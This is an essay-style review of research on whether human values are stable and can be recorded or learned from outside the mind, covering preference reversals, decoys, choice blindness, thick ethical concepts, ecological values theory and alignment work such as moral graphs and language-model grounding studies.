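Similar reversals occur when lives are at stake. In a study Slovic reports, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A government trying to learn how citizens weigh lives against money would get almost opposite results from the two surveys.

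### How an unwanted pen sells a better one

Adding an option that almost nobody wants can also shift people's choices. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen. In one group, 64% took the money and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%, and the share choosing the money fell to 52%.

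This *decoy effect* breaks the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular, which Rath et al. call regularity in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*. If everyone had ranked the three options beforehand, anyone who picked the nice pen out of three would also have picked it out of two, so adding the plain pen could not have increased the nice pen's share.

The effect is less dependable than this example suggests. In the experiments in *Attraction to similar options*, people chose the option that the decoy favoured 52% of the time on average, against 50% by chance, and some people consistently moved away from it. In *Attract the best*, a decoy raised the favoured product's share from 52.5% to 76% among unhealthy foods but lowered it from 53.4% to 42% among healthy ones. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that decoys usually stop working when people taste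 a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a quality score. But *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* finds the effect in shoppers' wine purchases. Decoys therefore show that people don't always consult a fixed ranking, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens outside experiments.

### Defending the opposite view

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly switch what someone chose and see whether they notice. In the first of these, people looked at pairs of pictures of faces and said which face they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other picture. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people reported only 13% of the swaps, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

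In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did the same with moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip carrying two of the statements came off, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. Someone who had put a 9 beside a statement opposing mass government surveillance of email now found the 9 beside one supporting it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

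Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants left at least one uncorrected. In addition, 53% argued for the opposite of an original answer clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking. People who thought they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

People who don't object to a swap may still have a view, since they may be too polite to object or may assume they misread the question. In an experiment with teenagers, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that about one in ten pointed out a swap at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have said so because they didn't want to admit they had been fooled. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that people detect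 some swaps without reporting them.

Hall and colleagues found that people were more likely to correct a reversal if their original rating was far from the middle of the scale. This suggests that many had an attitude they could compare with what was on the page, although turning a 9 into a 1 is also a bigger change than turning a 6 into a 4. People still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme ratings.

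The experiment is stronger evidence about how people explain their attitudes than about the attitudes themselves. A person's fluent defence of a view doesn't show that she held it a minute earlier. Defending it may also change what she prefers afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites findings that people come to like the option that was swapped in for their original choice more.

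### Asking the same moral question again

A simpler test is to ask people the same thing twice, without tricks. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six imaginary cases in which someone could sacrifice one life to save five, and asked them again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 14% of cases people switched sides, moving an average of 3.6 points on a seven-point scale.

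A change of mind for a good reason needn't be a sign of instability, but only about 19% of these reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them. When the researchers asked a third time, people who had already reversed a judgement were more likely to do so again.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs of patients appeared in every session. In one hard case, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years and had no dependants. Participants went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time in this case, compared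 with 1% of the time or less in three easy cases where nearly everyone agreed.

Someone with fixed values could produce this pattern too. If she is noisily rational, she will pick a patient who seems 1.8 units more deserving than the other about 86% of the time, and one who seems 4.6 units more deserving about 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that people did change their answers most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

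It is harder to tell whether the weights stay fixed. The researchers fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 83% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 78%, but these were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise, so the gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other. Because 60 answers aren't enough to fit a model precisely, even the models of an imaginary participant who always followed one rule agreed on only 89% of pairs. Real people still fell short of that, either because they made mistakes or because their weights had changed.

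Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often in the harder cases. Some came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A machine that learns from their choices should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from further thought, but the choices alone don't show which it was.

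### The case for stable values

Broad values look much more stable in Schwartz's surveys. He asks people how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, or how closely they resemble someone who, for example, thinks it important to be loyal to friends. He arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and values concerning novelty and independence lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

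The circle predicts how people's answers will vary together. Someone who gives power more weight than her other values tends to give universalism less. Schwartz published results from 20 countries in 1992, and researchers have since found roughly the same structure in dozens more. If people invented their answers from scratch, it would be surprising to find the same pattern in so many languages. But the pattern could partly reflect shared ideas about which values go together. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) also acknowledges that the theory may exaggerate how universal the values are.

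Studies that follow the same adults for several years also tend to find sizeable correlations between their earlier and later scores. Those correlations measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone's security score rose by the same amount after a war, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone's values had changed.

These scores are also averages of several answers, which makes them steadier than any one answer. Suppose half of the variation in each answer comes from a lasting value and the other half from passing moods and slips. Single answers given on two occasions will then correlate at 0.5, but averages of six answers will correlate at about 0.86. So a person's answers to many questions can together show a stable value clearly, even if her answer to any one of them is unreliable.

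### Do people discover what they prefer?

Plott, who had helped confirm that preference reversals were real, later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. It holds that people have settled preferences but need practice and feedback to learn what they are and how to act on them. On this view, a student who misprices an unfamiliar bet can still have settled preferences, just as someone who orders badly from a menu in a language she barely reads can still have settled tastes in food.

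The main evidence comes from markets. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) reports one team's work. Collins and James (2015) describe its result as a reduction in reversals and point out that the study changed the task by replacing individual pricing with a market involving several people. In some other experiments, the reversals that remained after practice went equally often in both directions, as they might if people had settled preferences and sometimes made mistakes.

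But penalties for inconsistency would make people consistent even if they had no preference to discover. The woman with the two bets could avoid losing money either by lowering her price for the riskier bet or by choosing it over the safer one. A better test would put two groups of similar people into markets with different starting prices. If people were discovering preferences they already had, both groups should end up at similar prices.

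The hypothesis is most plausible for things people choose often and can judge by the results, such as coffee or films. Few people choose a career more than a handful of times, and people who decide who should get a kidney in a hypothetical case never find out whether they were right. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants became slightly more consistent with repetition, with the correlation rising from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two. This is weak evidence that they were discovering their values, because they may have remembered their earlier answers.

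### Fixed values and distorted comparisons

Another defence of stable values is that people see the options inaccurately. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats, scoring each out of ten for location and price. One gets 8 for location and 4 for price, and the other gets the reverse. She cares equally about location and price, so the flats tie. Now suppose she judges each difference relative to the range of scores in front of her, similar to how some neurons adapt to the range of rewards on offer. With two flats, each has an advantage of 4 points out of a range of 4, which counts as 1.

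A third flat then comes up with 8 for location and 2 for price. This decoy is worse than the first flat, so she won't take it, but it widens the range of price scores from 4 points to 6. The second flat's advantage on price now counts as only 4/6, or about 0.67, while the first flat's advantage on location still counts as 1. She now picks the first flat, even though she cares about location and price as much as she did before.

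Decoys affect more than preferences, which makes this kind of account more credible. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists studies that found the effect in simple perceptual decisions and in slime mould. Two shapes have fixed sizes even if a decoy changes which one looks bigger, so a decoy changing someone's preference doesn't by itself show that they lack stable values.

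Noise might explain some preference reversals in a similar way. A sensible price for the safer bet can't exceed $4, so mistakes will mostly make it too low, but a price for the riskier bet could be as much as $12 too high. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that mistakes were equally likely in both directions. But the mistakes would have to be very large, because students selling the riskier bets asked on average $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, other students named the most they would pay for bets of this kind, and their offers averaged four cents below what the bets were worth.

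These models show that people could have fixed values and still make unstable choices, but not that people actually have such values. Anyone who wanted to recover those values would have to correct for the distortions, and that requires a normative assumption. In the case of the flats, the modeller has to decide that the tie reveals what the woman cares about and that her later choice doesn't. Someone else could say that seeing a third flat helped her realise how much location mattered to her.

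### Are only the broad values stable?

Both Schwartz's results and the experiments would make sense if people had stable broad values but worked out case by case what those values required. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that brings jobs to a region but also pollutes it. One person might support the factory and another oppose it, both out of concern for the community. A single person could also go back and forth while her concern for the community stayed the same.

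People's responses to general moral statements are no more stable than their judgements about particular cases. Hall and colleagues' participants corrected 44% of the reversals of abstract principles and 50% of the reversals of concrete issues. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at repeat tests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people whether they agree with general moral statements. One study found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for its five scales and another found 0.46 to 0.75, so the 0.66 for particular dilemmas is not unusually low.

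People seem fairly steady about which considerations count and in which direction, but much less steady about how much weight to give each. In the kidney studies, almost nobody wavered when nearly everything favoured one patient, but people did waver when years of life favoured one patient and time spent waiting favoured the other. Answers in the road safety surveys likewise differed on the price of a life, but not on whether saving lives is good.

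Hall and colleagues' results are less of an exception than they appear, because some of the principles they asked about concerned trade-offs, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare ahead of their personal integrity. A participant who defended both answers within ten minutes might have cared about welfare and integrity throughout. The researchers didn't test whether she would also have defended the claim that welfare doesn't matter at all, and it would be surprising if she had.

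### What to write on the list

Someone could therefore list many of the things a person cares about with some confidence. The list would be less reliable about how she trades them off, and a machine acting for her would need that information whenever two of her values conflicted. Asking her once would give an exact answer, but asking differently or a week later might give another. It would be more accurate to ask several times by several methods and record a range where the answers disagree.

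Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended going further when researchers ask the public to put a price on things like clean air. They thought researchers should work less like archaeologists and more like architects, taking people through each part of the problem to help them build a view they can defend. This is a sensible way to make a decision, but whoever designs the process partly shapes the result.

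In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 people play the bets for real money, then interviewed 11 who had given inconsistent answers and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how someone could use their answers to take their winnings. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings. Anyone listing those two people's preferences would have to include the contradiction or choose for them which answer to leave out.

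## Can values be understood from outside the way of life that has them?

Anyone who lists a person's values has to put them into words, and whoever uses the list has to know what those words apply to. Suppose the list includes "don't be cruel". Calling an act cruel condemns it, but also describes it, because an act that harms nobody can't be cruel. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate *thick*. "Brave", "rude" and "chaste" are thick too. "Good", "wrong" and "ought" are *thin*, because they evaluate but describe very little. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced these labels in 1985.

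In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that thick concepts, such as cruelty, can't be separated into a neutral description and a judgement. If they could be, replacing each thick word in a list of values with its description would let anyone follow the list, even a machine with no idea why people mind cruelty.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider trying to learn the community's word for it. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out the argument with the word "chaste":

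1. If "chaste" combines an attitude with a neutral description that fits everything the community calls chaste and nothing else, then an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without understanding why anyone admires chastity.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. So "chaste" can't be divided up in this way.

The second premise is plausible because simple descriptions soon fail. The outsider might guess that "chaste" describes people who have little sex. But the community may call a faithful wife with six children chaste, but not a man who chases women without success. If the outsider adds a condition about marriage, he still has to guess about a widow who remarries within a month, or a nurse who washes male patients. Someone who understood what the community was trying to protect could make a much better guess about the nurse.

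McDowell required the outsider only to try to make sense of the community's admiration, not to share it. Williams, who took up the argument, thought an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept. So even if the argument succeeds, someone could apply another person's values without holding them. The argument rules out only a learner who matches neutral features and never asks what the concept is for.

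Williams also thought that people could lose a thick concept by reflecting on it. He imagined a *hypertraditional society*, whose members use thick concepts but never ask whether their way of life is a good one. They can know that an act is "gopa" (a word made up by the philosopher Allan Gibbard). If one of them asks whether gopa acts are good, she may stop using the concept and so no longer know which acts are gopa. This would be a problem for anyone who records people's values by asking them to reflect. But *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that she might keep the concept and only stop approving of gopa acts. Many people who don't admire chastity can still tell who is chaste.

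### What do cruel acts have in common?

McDowell's second premise is easiest to explain if neutral terms can't capture what cruel acts have in common. However many cruel acts someone lists in such terms, there may be no way to pick out the rest without using the idea of cruelty. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called this *shapelessness*. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt and forgetting to put a friend on a guest list can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel. Refusing can be kind if it protects her teeth, but sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

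These examples show that no short description works, but they don't show that none could. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that shapelessness may be true for all we know.

The philosopher R. M. Hare rejected the second premise. He thought an outsider could notice how a new case resembled those the community had already judged, and apply the word accordingly. He added that people can already use a word like "chaste" neutrally by putting it in scare quotes. McDowell's followers reply that the similarities are evaluative, so the outsider would not see them. If Hare is right, a neutral list of someone's values is possible, though it might be very long.

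Väyrynen has a different reply, which doesn't depend on who wins that argument. He points out that people can't define "painful", "horse" or "red" in other terms either. If nobody can say what cruel acts share without using the word "cruel", that may be an ordinary fact about words and not something special about values. This seems right. Children learn "red" from examples, without a definition, so another system might learn "cruel" the same way, even if nobody can define it in other terms.

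A defender of McDowell can answer that a child needs colour vision to learn "red" from examples, and may need something comparable to learn "cruel", such as a sense of what hurts people and why they mind it. Without that sense, a learner could memorise Little's cases and still be unable to tell whether a new case was cruel.

### Taking "cruel" apart

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that an outsider couldn't learn a thick concept without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes thick concepts impossible to divide into description and evaluation. They think McDowell considered only the crudest way of dividing them, in which the description alone settles what the word applies to, and they propose two others.

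On one analysis, a just distribution is roughly one that is good because of some feature of how it shares things out. The analysis doesn't specify the feature, so applying the concept requires a judgment about which features make a distribution good. Suppose two people earn €400 together, one by working 30 hours and the other by working 10. An egalitarian thinks the just split is €200 each, while someone who thinks pay should be proportional to effort prefers €300 and €100. Both use the same concept but disagree about what makes a distribution good. An outsider who knew only the descriptive part of the concept would know that justice concerns how people share things, but couldn't predict either answer.

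In their other pattern, the description itself includes a second evaluation. On this account, a courageous act is one that is good because the person accepts harm for something worth more than the harm. The Spartans who died defending Greece at Thermopylae were courageous, but someone who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. An observer has to judge what is worth dying for to tell the two apart.

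Cruelty works in the same way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody could replace "cruel" with a description like "causes deep suffering". Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they weren't usually cruel. And someone who deliberately leads a young person into dissipation, to prevent them from fulfilling a great talent, may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty means causing something *bad* for someone because you want it to happen or don't care that it does. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and a wasted talent is bad even if it doesn't hurt.

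McDowell's supporters could object that this gets the order backwards, because people must first recognise courage or cruelty in order to judge what is good or bad in the relevant way. Elstein and Hurka find that implausible. They think the Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth saving, not the other way round. This is convincing for courage but less so for "lewd". Adapting an idea of Gibbard's, they analyse "lewd" as meaning wrong because it somehow passes the limits on sexual display. It is hard to see how an outsider could work out where those limits lie without learning how the community feels about lewdness.

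If Elstein and Hurka are right, values like the woman's objection to cruelty can be described separately, but the description has a gap that only her other values can fill. A machine that applied their formula but counted only pain as bad would not classify Putnam's second case as cruel. It would also need information about what she considers bad for people and how bad she considers each thing, which is a lot but less than her whole way of life.

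### Loaded words

Blackburn doubts that evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "frugal" and "cute". "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. He regards such words as loaded, meaning that people commonly use them to express approval or disapproval. He also thinks critics need to be able to separate the description from the attitude. When men admire adult women as "cute", he argues, they are responding to an infantile and unthreatening appearance, and nobody could object to that response without distinguishing the appearance from the admiration. His opponents can reply that a critic may treat description and attitude as inseparable in the concept and still argue that nothing about such an appearance deserves admiration.

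Väyrynen supports a view like Blackburn's with evidence about what people can say without contradicting themselves. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint can deny that a woman's restraint makes her any better, while leaving open whether she is chaste. In Matti Eklund's example, someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes next year's will be. If "lewd" meant something bad, this hope should sound as odd as hoping for a bad carnival. But calling an act cruel and then denying that it was bad in any way does sound contradictory. So the evidence may differ from word to word, and people's intuitions about such sentences aren't always firm.

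On Blackburn's view, an observer could know exactly which people a woman calls chaste and still not know whether she cares about chastity. She may have learned the word from her grandmother and stopped admiring what it describes. A record of her values would then need to include both what the word covers and how she feels about it. Her feelings would be easy to transfer, but what the word covers might still be hard to transfer because, as Blackburn accepts, people's attitudes influence what they apply such words to.

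### Values on the road

McDowell's outsider has to understand a community's outlook, but an outlook is still something people have in their heads. In the 1990s the psychologists Bert Hodges and Reuben Baron began to develop a theory that places values outside people's heads. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2022), in *Ecological Values Theory*, describe values as demands that a whole system of people, things and activities makes on anyone who takes part in it. On their view, values don't belong to individuals or societies, and they aren't properties of objects.

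Their main example is driving. A woman driving to her grandmother's house has a goal, obeys traffic rules and depends on natural laws such as those of friction. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi argue that these don't fully explain how she drives. Traffic works only if drivers are also accurate, quick, safe, fair to each other and willing to trust strangers. No value always takes priority. Speed may matter more than safety on one stretch of road and less on the next, and sometimes a driver has to speed up to be safe. A driver also has to look where she is going. Looking isn't her goal, and no law of nature makes her do it, but driving would break down if people didn't.

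An observer's theory of what people value can change what the observer counts as a mistake. In experiments on judging how soon a vehicle will reach an obstacle, people tend to expect the collision too early, and women often do so more than men. Researchers described the men as more accurate. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi reply that the researchers could equally have described the women as safer, since a driver who expects a collision too early will brake in time. An observer who assumed that drivers wanted only accuracy would attribute their caution to faulty planning, while one who knew what driving demands might conclude that drivers value caution.

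They apply the same idea to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asch asked people in small groups to judge the lengths of lines. On 12 of 18 rounds, everyone else in the group was working for him and gave the same wrong answer first. Participants still gave their own answer on about two-thirds of those rounds, though textbooks often present the result as proof that people follow the crowd. The median participant disagreed nine times and went along three times. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi think most participants were trying both to be truthful and to show that they took the others seriously, which they could do by disagreeing often and agreeing occasionally.

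That explanation fits the median, but so does the older one, that people sometimes gave in because they feared ridicule. Agreement fell sharply when participants didn't have to answer in front of the group, as one would expect if they were afraid.

A later experiment gives the theory better support. Hodges and colleagues seated two people where they could see the answer to a question and a third where she could not. She heard the other two answer correctly and could have repeated what they said. The researchers predicted that people in her position would sometimes give a different answer, to avoid implying that they had seen something they hadn't. Participants in that position made up a wrong answer about 30% of the time. They did so more often after the researchers had primed them to think about truthfulness, even when correct answers earned money. Some may have suspected that the experiment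 was testing whether they would copy, but neither a wish to be right nor a wish to fit in explains the result well.

A researcher who treated those answers as ordinary attempts to be correct would have concluded that the participants were careless or bad at the task. She would have needed to know where they were sitting, and what the others knew about it, to see that they were being honest. This is good evidence that an observer needs to know the social situation to *identify* someone's values. It is weaker evidence that the values are located in the situation, because a participant's concern for honesty could be in her head even if it shows only in company.

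### Whose values are they?

If values belong to the whole system of traffic, it is unclear whose they are. Two drivers on the same road face the same demands for speed and safety, but only one would rather arrive late than overtake on a bend. The theory explains why both have to care about safety to some degree, but not how they differ, which matters if a machine is going to drive one of them home. A woman who lives beside the road may wish there were no traffic at all, and what keeps the traffic flowing doesn't explain her wish.

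A practice can also work well and still be bad. A gang of pickpockets, for example, needs accuracy, speed and mutual trust to work well. Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi can reply that values correct one another, and that the gang fails by the standard of justice once we count its victims as part of the system. That is a fair reply, but someone has to decide how far the system extends, and the gang would leave its victims out. As in the example of the late slice of cake, that decision relies on a normative assumption.

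Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi would probably not regard this as a defect. They are looking for standards people can use to criticise themselves and get better at what they do, and those standards can't simply be whatever each person happens to want. But an economist or a programmer who asks about a particular customer is asking a different question. The theory is more useful for finding out what a job such as nursing or refereeing requires of whoever does it than for telling one nurse's values from another's.

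In *Values in Contexts*, the philosopher Barry Smith (2015) holds that values exist only as parts of larger wholes, but he also discusses how some wholes outlast their members. A language or a legal system doesn't depend on any particular person, only on having enough people to fill certain roles, and they can be replaced one at a time. If the manners at the birthday party are like this, they are separable from any one guest's mind, since they would survive her moving away, but not from everyone's. A machine could perhaps take up one of the roles, but it is much less clear whether the practice would survive if machines filled all of them.

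### What preferences leave out

The same dispute has reached AI research. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised the approach they called *preferentist*, which treats a person's values as a ranking of outcomes for a machine to satisfy. Smart and colleagues built on that critique in a review of 94 alignment papers and found that most never defined values. They conclude that the field often reduces alignment to maximising utility, and that this separates values from the settings in which people live by them. They also worry that developers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and models that judge other models, which could leave people fewer ways to contest a system's values.

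Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, develop the criticism in three ways. A ranking mixes values with everything else that affects choices. If a man puts his career before his family, the ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his father. A ranking also leaves out reasons. It can't easily show that someone values honesty *because* it makes trust possible, so it gives no guidance about a case where honesty would destroy trust. Finally, a ranking leaves out social meaning. People bow or applaud because that is how one shows respect or appreciation where they live, so it would be strange to explain bowing as a personal liking for it.

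Defenders of preferences can repair the ranking, for example by leaving out choices people make while addicted or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that these repairs also need normative assumptions, about what counts as addiction or full information. They also argue, in line with McDowell's view, that to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as whether the person would keep a promise under pressure. Only a researcher who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions.

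Edelman and colleagues aren't satisfied with plain text either. Suppose a developer instructs a system to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving them would help him pass and refusing might help him learn, but the instruction doesn't specify which kind of help counts. Plain text also allows slogans. Someone who writes "family values" might be expressing a considered view about raising children, or just showing which side they are on.

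### How a thick model records a value

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they talk about. They describe four kinds of restriction, and a model may use several:

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| A value must be part of living well, not just a means to something else | Getting rich doesn't count if the money is only for other things |
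| It must be connected to a real practice or situation | A community must actually accept a norm and live by it |
| It must serve the purpose that values or norms serve | Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many settings |
| It must improve on another value | Respect for a listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful |

Their most developed example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who represent a value as an *attentional policy*, the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviewed people about difficult questions, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience and connect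 her choice to her own faith and conscience. The system recorded these considerations as the value.

Participants then judged whether someone in a particular situation would become wiser by moving from one value to another. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, a network whose arrows point from each value to one that people considered wiser in that situation. A developer could use the values that rank highest in the graph to write or select the system's replies. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

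This keeps much more of the context than a ranking does. A concern that a girl should be able to talk to someone wise gives guidance on what to tell her if she asks about leaving her church, while a ranking of "advise her to keep the baby" above "advise her to have an abortion" does not. Because the arrows are tied to situations, the graph can also show one value as wiser for advising a frightened teenager and another for advising a doctor.

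But the interviews seem to have removed something too. A participant who quotes the Bible may believe that God forbids abortion, and that obeying God is part of living well. By the first restriction in the table, that would be a value. Yet the record includes mentors and conscience, which are compatible with either decision, and leaves out the prohibition. Edelman and colleagues see filtering out ideology as an advantage of the method. Someone who shares the participant's faith might think it filtered out her religion and kept the parts that secular people can accept. The finished record doesn't show whether her answer changed because she reached a deeper value or because the interviewer's questions helped her construct a new one.

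The words on the record are also thick. "Trusted mentors with more life experience" could describe a patient aunt, or an older man who has won the girl's trust in order to control her. Any reader who cares about her will see that the man doesn't count, but nothing in the phrase excludes him. Writing a value down preserves its context for readers who already understand most of it. Language models may understand much of this context from human writing, but then the model supplies the context and the record only points to it.

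Practices also change after someone has described them. Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that ban members of a minority for using a slur the group has reclaimed. A better record would include who may use the word and to whom, but the group may revise those rules within a few years, and younger members may already disagree with older ones. A system that relied on the record would need some continuing contact with the group, so that members could correct the record.

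Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The 89% figure shows that people liked the process, but it doesn't show that a machine could apply the results as they would. McDowell's argument suggests a way to test that: researchers could give the recorded values to people from a very different background, ask them to judge new cases, and compare their verdicts with those of the original participants. If McDowell is right, the newcomers should do badly until they begin to see why anyone would want the girl to talk to a mentor.

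## How much of a person's values can be learned from words and choices?

Language models have no body and had no childhood, but they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many arguments about what is cruel, fair or rude. If a language model could predict what people would care about in new cases, values would be separable from human minds in the sense that they could be transferred, at least to a machine that had already learned a great deal about people.

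Predicting what people in general will say is easier than predicting what one person will say, but a system could do both without caring about anyone's values. A con man may know that most people hate being lied to, and that the widow he is visiting would forgive a lie told to protect her son. He uses both facts to get her savings. Nearly all experiments on this subject test prediction, so they can show whether a system has learned what a person values, but not whether it would treat that person well.

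### What can a system learn about bodies from text?

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the ratings with surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Of the 18 questions, six asked how much people experience what a word stands for through a particular sense, such as smell, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hand. The other seven were not about the senses or movement, and one of them asked whether the word stands for something good or bad.

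The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with one another. On the seven general questions, they found no sign that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in words. But even GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, gave ratings of good and bad that correlated with people's at 0.90. This rating is the closest to a value of all the features in the study, and models seem to learn it well from text. It is also the easiest part of knowing what people value, since almost everyone already knows that injuries are bad.

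Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns on features such as taste, emotion and morality correlated with people's ratings at 0.76. The researchers estimate that ratings from two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.87. Larger models generally did better.

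The models did much worse when the researchers asked them to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and association with other words. They then checked whether the words that led people to mention feelings, for example, also led the models to mention them. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models' answers included more word associations and fewer mentions of feelings than people's did, and larger models' answers were no closer to people's. The human answers in this experiment were in German and the models' in English, but a second experiment with different words gave much the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

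So a model may rate "eviction" as frightening when asked, yet draw up a plan for evicting a family without bringing up that fear. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because listing associations is very different from making plans. People who share someone's values, by contrast, usually notice what matters to her without being prompted.

A model seems able to learn the missing knowledge about bodies without having a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of 2,358 words. For words outside that training set, the match between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. People born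 blind likewise learn a good deal about colour from conversation.

But what the model learned didn't carry over to every kind of task. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved, and on 5 of the 11 features they were no better than before. Someone who used one kind of question to teach a machine about a person's values would have to check that it could also answer other kinds.

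### Ten million choices

Choices might reveal things that people don't put into words. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text and trained Llama, a language model from Meta, to predict the roughly 10.7 million choices that 60,092 participants made in them. They called the resulting model Centaur. The parts they added were only 0.15% of Llama's size, so Centaur still relied heavily on what Llama had learned from text.

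The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and in experiments on logic and moral decisions, although its training had included no experiments of those kinds.

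Many of the experiments involve gambling, memory or finding out which of several options pays best, so they show more about how people pursue a goal than about which goals they would choose. Centaur also learns people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't show whether the birthday guest wants the late slice of cake. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no mechanism for how people think.

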